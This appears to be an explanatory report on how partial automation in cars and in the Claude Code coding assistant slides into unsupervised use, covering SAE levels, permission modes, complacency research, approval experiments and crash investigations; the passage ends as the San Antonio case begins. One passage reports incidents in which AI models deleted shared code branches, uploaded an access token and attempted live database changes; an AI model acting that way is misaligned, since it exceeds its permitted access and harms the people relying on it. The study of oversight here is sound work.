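# How users turn partial automation into full autonomy in practice

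## Levels of automation and the supervision each one assumes

In partial automation, a machine carries out a task while a person watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. Many new cars drive this way on motorways, and many programmers work this way with coding assistants, which use a language model to edit files and run commands. Makers sell both in grades, and each grade assumes a certain amount of supervision. Ford, for example, tells owners of its BlueCruise system that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. In San Antonio in February 2024, a driver using BlueCruise at about 75 mph looked ahead for at most 0.4 of the five seconds before he hit a stationary car, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

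One such case cannot show how common the lapse is. To measure the gap between assumed and actual supervision across many users, researchers first need to know what supervision each level of automation requires.

### The six driving levels

The levels of automation usually used for cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the document in 2014, and the US road safety regulator has since adopted its levels.

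The levels divide up what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which covers what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, controlling speed, and watching for hazards and responding to them, but not choosing the destination. A feature's level depends mainly on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, and who acts as the fallback, taking over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle.

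| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
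| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a set speed regardless of traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which slows down behind another car, is Level 1. A system that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, such as Ford's BlueCruise, is Level 2.

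The last column refers to the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions for which the maker designed a system. A domain might be slow motorway traffic in fair weather, or a single military base in daylight. A level means little without its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but SAE International regards a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather as much harder to build. The numbers name divisions of labour, and SAE rejects reading them as a ranking of quality or sophistication.

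### Where the duty to watch changes hands

The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for supervision. A Level 2 system recognises only some of the objects and events on a road, so the driver has to supervise it by monitoring what it does, correcting it, and handling whatever it misses. If it fails to detect a stalled car, it can't warn the driver, who has to notice the car unaided.

At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, and SAE International states that the user need not supervise it. The user must still be receptive, which SAE compares to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. When a Level 3 system nears its limits, it issues a request to intervene, then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user prepares for a takeover, the moment when a person resumes control from the automation. The user should also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a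 burst tyre, even without a request. A user may be able to read a book and remain receptive, but not sleep. Only systems at Level 4 and above bring the car to a safe stop by themselves if nobody responds.

Responsibility for keeping within the operational design domain also shifts from the driver to the system between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver decides whether the road and weather suit the system, although the manufacturer may add restrictions. Level 3 and 4 features must prevent their own use outside the domain.

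The two levels can look alike to a driver for hours, because the car steers, brakes and holds its lane in both. They differ only when something happens that the system cannot handle, so a driver learns very little from a long run of uneventful trips about which kind of system the car is using.

### Hands, eyes and driver monitoring

A car that lets the driver release the wheel can still be Level 2, because the SAE levels do not depend on where the driver's hands are. BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and only up to 80 mph. In both modes, according to the NTSB, the driver must watch the road at all times. Eyes-free driving, which is easy to confuse with hands-free driving, begins at Level 3, where the user may look elsewhere until the system issues a request to take over.

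Drivers can watch the road without looking at it continuously. SAE International notes that people driving ordinary cars glance away to read a sign or tune a radio and still drive competently. A glance at the dashboard is therefore weak evidence of driver disengagement, which means that the driver has stopped attending to the road, not that the system has switched off. Longer and repeated glances are better evidence.

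Manufacturers fit driver monitoring systems, which use sensors to infer whether a driver is paying attention and issue alerts when attention seems to lapse. SAE describes this monitoring as chiefly a guard against misuse, including over-reliance, or depending on automation more than its design or reliability warrants. SAE considers it most useful at Levels 2 and 3. Field evidence on Level 1 has shown little misuse, and at Level 4 and above a lapse by the user does no harm because the system handles the fallback itself.

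The sensors measure attention only indirectly. Some detect the torque that a resting hand applies to the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. Others use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. The BlueCruise version in the San Antonio car used the camera in both modes and the torque sensor only in the hands-required mode. According to the NTSB, it first warned the driver after 15 seconds without force on the wheel or after five seconds of continuous looking away. If the driver's eyes stayed off the road, the alerts grew more urgent, and eventually the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop. Looking at the road for 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the five-second timer.

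### Permission modes in a coding assistant

The levels of automation in Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, are called permission modes. They determine which actions the assistant may take without first asking the user. Any setting that lets it act without asking is a form of auto-approve, and these settings differ in how many actions they cover.

Manual mode is the strictest of the everyday choices. Claude Code reads files freely, but before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, it shows a permission prompt asking the user to approve that action. The user must judge each action on the spot. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* suggests this setting for sensitive work and for users who want to review every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts and describes "approval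 fatigue", the tendency to stop paying close attention after many clicks. The 93% figure alone does not show how often users read a sound proposal and agreed with it, or how often they clicked without reading.

When a user accepts edits in advance, Claude Code can create, edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. It still asks before running most other commands. Anthropic intends this mode for people who will review the changes afterwards instead of approving each one beforehand. They can review them in their editor or through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project so that programmers can compare and restore them.

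Allow rules differ from modes in that they apply on top of one. An allow rule is a saved setting that approves a whole class of commands in advance, so the user judges the class only once, when saving the rule. A narrow rule might cover the single command that runs a project's tests. A broad one might cover every command that starts the Python interpreter, and since a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can do, that rule approves almost anything. Anthropic's developer tools request a decision only when blocking rules, the permission mode and allow rules have not already settled the matter. With broad enough rules, a user may hardly ever be asked for approval, even in a session labelled Manual. Anthropic reports that many users had set up such blanket rules for convenience, and Claude Code suspends the broadest of them whenever it enters auto mode.

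In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Its review concentrates on commands and network access, and reads and ordinary edits within the project mostly skip it. The user sets the direction of the work, receives notice of blocked actions, and answers prompts again if the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace human review of sensitive operations. The user therefore still has to recognise which operations are sensitive, without a prompt to mark them.

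Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that developers had to switch on. That changed quickly, and Anthropic now documents it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Programmers who never open the settings now usually start with a machine reviewing actions, instead of being prompted for nearly every one as they were before.

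Bypass mode switches off permission prompts, with a few exceptions such as commands that would delete the user's home directory, so nobody reviews the individual actions. Another setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, removes the home directory exception too. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access, where the assistant cannot damage the rest of the computer. The user is therefore responsible for checking that the environment is isolated before work starts. On first use, a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for whatever follows. Once accepted, it normally doesn't appear in later sessions.

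Two other modes don't fit neatly into this sequence. In plan mode, the assistant researches and proposes changes, and the user reviews the plan before any editing begins. A mode for unattended scripts blocks every action that would otherwise require a permission prompt, so the assistant can run without a person but has very little freedom.

### Misuse, and the level in use

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the study of automation its standard vocabulary in a 1997 paper, *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*. They defined use as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, as when an operator stops monitoring a system that still needs it. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of frequent false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for its effects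 on the people who must work with it.

SAE International uses "misuse or abuse" for the conduct of users, so the term "abuse" needs care. The choice of word also implies who is at fault. When a driver stops watching a Level 2 car after an hour of empty motorway, one observer may call it misuse by the driver, while another may call it abuse by the maker, who gave a person a dull monitoring job that people do badly. Each description suggests a different remedy.

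A driver's behaviour does not change the level of the car, because SAE assigns levels according to what the maker intends a feature to do, not by measurement on the road. A driver who fails to watch the road is still classed as the driver, and someone who has improperly fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still officially the user ready to take over. This rule is sensible for classifying products, since a feature should not change category whenever someone stops paying attention, but it provides no term for how the person is actually behaving.

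The designed level is the degree of automation the maker assigns to a feature, together with the human role it assumes. The level in use is how the person and machine actually divide the work on a given trip or task. The level in use can exceed the designed level, as it did in San Antonio, or fall below it, as when a driver keeps both hands on the wheel in a hands-free mode or a programmer in auto mode reads every changed line.

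Full autonomy in practice, on this account, means that the machine acts and nobody is in a position to catch its errors in time. This can happen even when no error occurs, as when a driver sleeps in a Level 2 car that arrives safely. It can also happen with a person present, as when a programmer approves every prompt without reading it. A programmer who lets the assistant work alone for an hour and then inspects the result may still be well placed to catch a mistake, provided the mistake can still be corrected by then.

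Driving and programming differ on that proviso. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a driver has a few seconds at most to notice a stopped vehicle and act. A programmer can usually review a bad edit to a source file later and restore the old version. Some coding errors are harder to reverse, though, and reviewing them afterwards can be too late, as it is on the road. Anthropic lists examples from its own incident log in which its models deleted shared branches of code from a remote server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database.

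The other difference is what the maker permits. No Level 2 car officially allows the driver to stop watching, so a driver who does so is breaking the product's terms. Claude Code, however, offers an unsupervised mode called bypass mode. A programmer who runs it inside a sealed container is using the tool as Anthropic intends, but running it on a laptop that holds the passwords to a company's live systems is misuse.

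## Theory and experiments on why people stop watching

Psychologists knew that people supervise machines badly long before cars could steer themselves. The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who wrote about industrial plants. She argued that automating a process can add to its human operator's problems instead of removing them.

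Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching. Taking over requires practised skill and an understanding of what the process is doing, and automation weakens both. An operator who seldom controls the process by hand loses their sense of how it responds, because that knowledge comes from use and feedback. Working out the current state of the process also takes time, and an operator who was only watching when the fault appeared has to do it during the emergency. Faults tend to arise in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than routine work demanded, but has had less practice.

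So her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Another irony is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor it and judge whether it is doing the job properly.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument and contains no experiment of her own, so estimates of how large each effect is and how quickly it sets in have to come from other work.

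### Vigilance and complacency

Vigilance is sustained attention to something that rarely changes. Citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch a nearly static source of information effectively for more than about half an hour. She thought that people therefore couldn't watch continuously for unlikely faults, and that automatic alarms would have to do it. A Level 2 car has no such alarm for the hazards it fails to detect.

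Boredom is one explanation for the decline. Another is that staying constantly ready uses up a limited supply of attention, which would fit the high workload and stress that people report after monitoring a simulated automated car. Either way, a driver can lose track of the road without choosing to. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reviews the research on drivers who supervise automation and distinguishes those who pick up a phone from those whose minds wander on a monotonous road. An eye-tracking camera may detect the phone use but miss the mind wandering.

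Complacency has a different cause from the decline in vigilance over time on a task, which happens even when the operator doesn't particularly trust the machine. A complacent operator stops checking because they assume, without good grounds, that the machine is working properly.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their results as the first experimental evidence that complacency damages performance. An earlier report from the same laboratory, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives the design and results of what appears to be the same experiment. Twenty-four adults used a computer flight simulation with three tasks. They manually kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while the computer monitored four gauges for readings that drifted out of range.

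Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. Normally the computer detected a fault and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. For one group, the computer's reliability was constant, at either 14 or 9 faults caught per block. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, two hours in all.

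Both groups had detected faults well when they practised by hand, and their performance did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block onwards, the group whose automation varied in reliability did better. After the fourth, it was catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a complete failure. The constant-reliability group then improved but never reached the other group's level.

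Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". This is a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device, and each similar encounter strengthens it. Users have no reason to revise that attitude if the machine behaves the same way in every session.

Another possible explanation is that participants neglected the gauges because they were told to concentrate on the two manual tasks. But they were also told that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Anyone dividing their attention sensibly would have watched a less reliable computer more closely, yet within the constant-reliability group, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block detected no larger a share of them than people whose computer missed two. The subgroups were small, though, so a modest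 difference could have gone undetected.

When Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor only the gauges, detection was very efficient and the computer's reliability made no difference. On that evidence, a driver who does nothing but watch the road should do well, and trouble should begin when a phone or a conversation competes for attention. Mackworth's work suggests otherwise, since his observers' detection got worse even though they had nothing else to do. The rate of events probably explains the difference. People had to respond to the gauges between two and seven times every ten minutes, while a driver on a quiet motorway may wait weeks for the car to make a serious mistake.

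Short spells of automation seem to do less harm. In a companion experiment, the same laboratory automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and then returned it to manual control. People noticed only a quarter to a half of the small errors that the researchers planted in the automation, but their own performance afterwards showed no lasting loss.

In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not fix this. If so, how long someone has been driving or programming is a poor predictor of how well they will supervise automation.

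### Habituation and learned trust

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and it can happen even if a person doesn't believe the machine is safe. A programmer who thinks permission prompts are important may still have stopped taking in their content after the fortieth. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on computer security warnings, including brain-imaging, eye-tracking and field experiments by Anthony Vance and colleagues, in which repeated exposure reduced people's attention. The paper warns that when users repeatedly approve a coding assistant's requests, this may reflect fatigue and not preference. A tool that treats repeated approvals as a lasting wish to give it more freedom may therefore be acting on the user's inattention.

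Trust learned from uneventful use seems the most reasonable of these mechanisms. Every check that finds nothing takes some effort and seems unnecessary in hindsight. After a few months, the user has what feels like solid evidence that the system works, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of trials, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the highest failure rate that would still produce so clean a record at least 5% of the time. It satisfies

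(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

A driver who has covered 10,000 miles without once needing to step in can therefore rule out only failure rates above about one in every 3,300 miles. This is very weak assurance by the standards of ordinary driving. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) reports that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is one death per 91 million miles. Early estimates for 2026 are similar, at 0.99 per 100 million miles for the first quarter in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) and 1.12 for the first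 half of the year in the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. US police record roughly six million crashes a year, or about one every 550,000 miles, given the roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving implied by the 2025 figures.

The driver's clean record is thus compatible with a system that, unwatched, would crash 165 times as often as ordinary drivers do. Lowering the upper bound to the ordinary crash rate would take 1.65 million clean miles, or 165 years at 10,000 miles a year. The equivalent figure for the death rate is about 270 million miles.

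The same arithmetic explains why so many users sincerely report that their car never makes mistakes. Suppose a system would cause a crash every 100,000 miles without a person to correct it, more than five times the ordinary rate. About 90% of the people who drove it for 10,000 miles would never see it fail, and would have only good experiences to share with friends. If a million people drove that far, it would fail about 100,000 times.

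After a coding assistant has taken 500 actions without harm, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.6%, or 1.2 a day for a programmer whose assistant takes 200 actions daily. The true rate may be far lower. This upper bound assumes that the next 500 actions will resemble the last 500, which is often false. A programmer who has watched the assistant read files and run tests has learned almost nothing about how safely it will run its first command on a live database, just as a driver who has used automation only on dry motorways has learned little about how it performs in snow. A software update can also change the rate overnight, for better or worse. Records that pool millions of miles or actions can settle questions that a single user has too little experience to answer.

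### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Test-track research has shown that a driver can watch the road, see an obstacle and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, exposing a stationary garbage bag or inflatable car. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

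Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the same 76 drives in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The test car was a Volvo travelling at up to 70 km/h, and a safety driver in the back seat simulated part of the automation. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared with about three seconds (60 metres) left. The car did not brake or warn the driver. All the drivers had been told about the car's limits, and 60 had attended classroom training that included objects in the lane as an example.

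Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no measurable difference to whether they crashed. Nine of the 30 who were required to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were not. Crashes were much more closely related to how far drivers said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust ratings, and none of the 26 with low ratings crashed. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, and 95% said they had expected the car to act.

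The drivers gave those ratings after the event, as Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may explain it by saying that they trusted the car. On a closed track with staff in the back seat, a participant might also reasonably assume that nobody would let a real collision happen. These objections make the 28% less reliable as a forecast for public roads, but they cast less doubt on the finding that drivers can have their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, the two things that driver monitoring systems measure, while waiting for the car to respond. Earlier inattention still played a part, since 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little in the preceding half hour.

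Some failures leave even a ready driver too little time to react. In the simulator experiment in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a Level 2 system reached its steering limit in a bend, and none of the 32 drivers stayed in the lane. Moving the hands to the wheel added a step to the response, and steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. A crash during partial automation is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the driver had stopped watching.

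If passive watching is the problem, one remedy is to give the driver something to do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver keeps correcting the car. Under traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, then hands over the steering completely and resumes once the driver relaxes. Traded control is closer to the supervision that Bainbridge worried about.

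Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 drove a simulated country road in a virtual-reality headset, overtaking slower traffic. They made four drives in each mode, each lasting less than two minutes. The automation failed silently on every drive and steered towards a motorcyclist. Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a very large difference. They also kept a longer margin before a potential collision, but by only 0.35 standard deviations.

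The smaller number is probably the better guide, because the margin before a collision doesn't depend on how the driver's response was timed. George and colleagues timed it by the start of a conflict between driver and automation in one mode and by a transfer of authority in the other, which may explain part of the gap in reaction times. The drivers also knew that the automation might cause collisions, and they met a failure every couple of minutes, so the experiment could not show whether shared control keeps people alert through a month of uneventful commuting. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. Contrary to their expectations, drivers who felt more in control tended to react later.

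Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, let 29 people switch adaptive cruise control on and off freely during six simulated drives. They used it for less of the time when traffic was dense or roadworks closed lanes, but distracting them with mental arithmetic, done aloud, had no detectable effect on how much they used it. The sample was small, and adaptive cruise control is only Level 1 automation. Choosing when to switch a system on is also a different skill from watching it once it is running.

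### Approving what a coding assistant does

Programmers can answer permission prompts without reading them, so prompts may not solve the problem of passive watching, though they appear to. They do require a response, whereas a driver can doze while a partially automated car goes around a bend.

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

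The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while a person blocked only six that the check allowed. Another 110 commands would have passed both. Adding the testers' review to the check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Detection also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation and vigilance decline both predict this pattern. Anthropic does not state whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt before seeing it, and some of the fall would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. The drop hardly affects the main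 result, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

With more than a thousand testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the testers had little at stake. They worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and some may have guessed correctly that nothing they approved could do damage. A programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the prompts. But a programmer at work may go weeks without seeing a dangerous prompt, while every tester saw one within a single session, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment also can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake.

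Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells the alternative to manual review, and it published the figures in the announcement that made that alternative the default. It reports how many dangerous commands each method stopped but not how many harmless ones, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. These problems make 13.6% a poor estimate of what careful programmers achieve on code they care about, though they don't make a true human rate anywhere near 89% plausible. Anthropic's advice to keep human review for sensitive operations makes sense only if people review better when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

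Human reviewers scored better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

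Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped | Approval rate when prompted about an unrequested action | Time spent per person |
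|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s, including setup |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. The difference between them and the group that approved every action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the automated review group did not. Part of the reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the prompts arrived. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 by hand and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Nearly half the group approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.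 They still reported feeling as much in control as everyone else.

Yan could not establish why this group approved so much more. People may have felt that they had already made the important decisions when they wrote the rules, but the experiment didn't measure this. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. Repeating the analysis without these participants gave a similar result.

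The automated-review group is the most relevant to coding assistants. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user and cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. If fatigue were the main reason for careless approval, fewer prompts should have led to better decisions, but people in this group stopped no more of the doubtful actions. They did spend longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with eight, although a larger share of their prompts involved doubtful actions. An 18-action day may be too short for fatigue to set in. Unlike this model, Anthropic's auto mode usually blocks a doubtful action before it turns to the user.

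Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that call, people who reviewed each action still allowed 32% of the other departures from the task, and people who wrote rules allowed 61%. Yan's measure counts any departure from the task, including ones a user may welcome, whereas Anthropic's testers faced commands that were plainly dangerous.

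That makes it odder that Yan's participants, who were not programmers and faced milder actions, stopped around 60% of them when approving each one, while Anthropic's professionals stopped 14%. Yan described every action in plain language, naming the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a programmer has to work out the consequences of a technical command. Yan's participants also saw an unrequested action in more than a third of their prompts, so refusing never became unusual. In Anthropic's experiment, there was one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones.

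## What crash investigations found

The people in these experiments knew researchers were studying them, and most had nothing of their own at stake. Crashes on public roads involve real danger and drivers whom no researcher was watching, but investigators arrive afterwards and must infer what a driver was paying attention to from whatever the car recorded.

In the United States, the most detailed investigations of this kind come from the NTSB, an independent federal agency. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall and does not assign fault or legal liability. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. When the NTSB names a driver's over-reliance as a cause, it does so to help prevent similar crashes.

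### From recorded data to probable cause

The NTSB's report on two fatal 2024 crashes of Ford cars using BlueCruise shows what data investigators can get. Each car's airbag module stored speed, pedal use and steering for the last five seconds before impact. The driver monitoring system stored the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second over the same period, and one photograph from two seconds before impact. A third module should have stored two seconds of radar and camera data on the road ahead, but in the San Antonio crash it recorded nothing. Ford's wireless data programmes supplied scattered entries from earlier in each trip, such as alerts to the driver.

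Federal rules cover only the basic crash data in the airbag module. Ford recorded the rest voluntarily, and investigators needed the company's help and a tool from one of its suppliers to read it. The NTSB says that without that help, neither its staff nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

Investigators combine these records with police video, phone records, blood tests, interviews and measurements of the road. They work out how long the hazard was visible and whether an attentive driver would have had time to respond, then check whether the driver braked or steered. If the driver had time and did nothing, they look for the reason, ruling out causes such as bad weather or a mechanical defect. They consider over-reliance last. It is the least certain part of most of these findings because no sensor measures it, and the NTSB has to infer it from how the driver behaved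 and what the driver probably knew about the system.

### Four Tesla crashes

The NTSB investigated four crashes from 2016 to 2019 in which a Tesla driver was using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. It named the driver's inattention and over-reliance on Autopilot among the causes of each crash, and it also criticised the system's design.

| Crash | What happened | What the driver was doing | Hands detected on the wheel | Fault the NTSB found in the design |
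|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | Hit a lorry crossing the highway; the driver died | Not established | 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot | Allowed prolonged disengagement and use contrary to Tesla's guidance |
| Culver City, California, 2018 | Hit a stationary fire engine; nobody was hurt | Looking down, possibly at a phone, according to a witness | 51 seconds in nearly 14 minutes | Allowed the driver to disengage |
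| Mountain View, California, 2018 | Autopilot steered into the end of a barrier; the driver died | Probably playing a game on his phone | 34 of the last 60 seconds, but none of the last six | Monitored the driver's engagement ineffectively |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | Hit a lorry crossing the highway; the driver died | Not established | None in the last eight seconds or so | Allowed disengagement and use outside the operational design domain |

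These cars monitored attention by measuring the force the driver applied to the steering wheel. A light touch might not register, so drivers may have had their hands off the wheel for less time than the records suggest. The system could also miss distraction. In the Mountain View crash, the car detected the driver's hands for more than half of the final minute, during which he was probably playing a game.

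In Delray Beach, the driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the crash. Vigilance takes much longer than that to decline. If he was relying on the car too much, he had probably learned to do so on earlier trips.

A lorry driver's failure to give way also contributed to each of the two Florida crashes. The Williston and Delray Beach findings rest heavily on the drivers' lack of reaction, because investigators had no gaze data and no evidence of a particular distraction. In the test-track experiments, some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still waited for the car to deal with it. A lack of reaction therefore shows that supervision failed, but not whether the driver was looking elsewhere or saw the lorry and expected Autopilot to brake.

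### The regulator's pattern and the Benavides verdict

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, examined many more Autopilot crashes in less depth. It closed its investigation in April 2024, four months after Tesla recalled the cars to change Autopilot's safeguards. It had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as too little data, another road user being at fault or Autopilot not being in use.

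In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the largest group, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes that NHTSA could examine closely, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that could be used in a very wide range of conditions.

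In the other 256 crashes, the car ran off the road. In 145 of them, the road was slippery. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, usually by moving the wheel, and may have thought the car was still steering. These were failures of supervision too, but better monitoring of the driver's eyes would not necessarily have prevented them.

A Miami jury also weighed both the driver's fault and the manufacturer's in the case of Naibel Benavides Leon. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he dropped his phone and bent to pick it up. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and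 $200 million in punitive damages.

The case was before a federal appeals court in July 2026, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a report by the US outlet Electrek. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applying that limit to Tesla's $43 million share would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

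At trial, Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way. Both accounts can be true, because a driver can override part of a system and still depend on the rest. The jury evidently did not think that the override absolved Tesla. Its verdict divided responsibility in a single case and provides little evidence of how often other drivers behave as McGee did.

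### San Antonio

The two BlueCruise crashes are more informative than the earlier Tesla cases because the cars had cameras pointed at the driver. In San Antonio, on the night of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston and following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. Its driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

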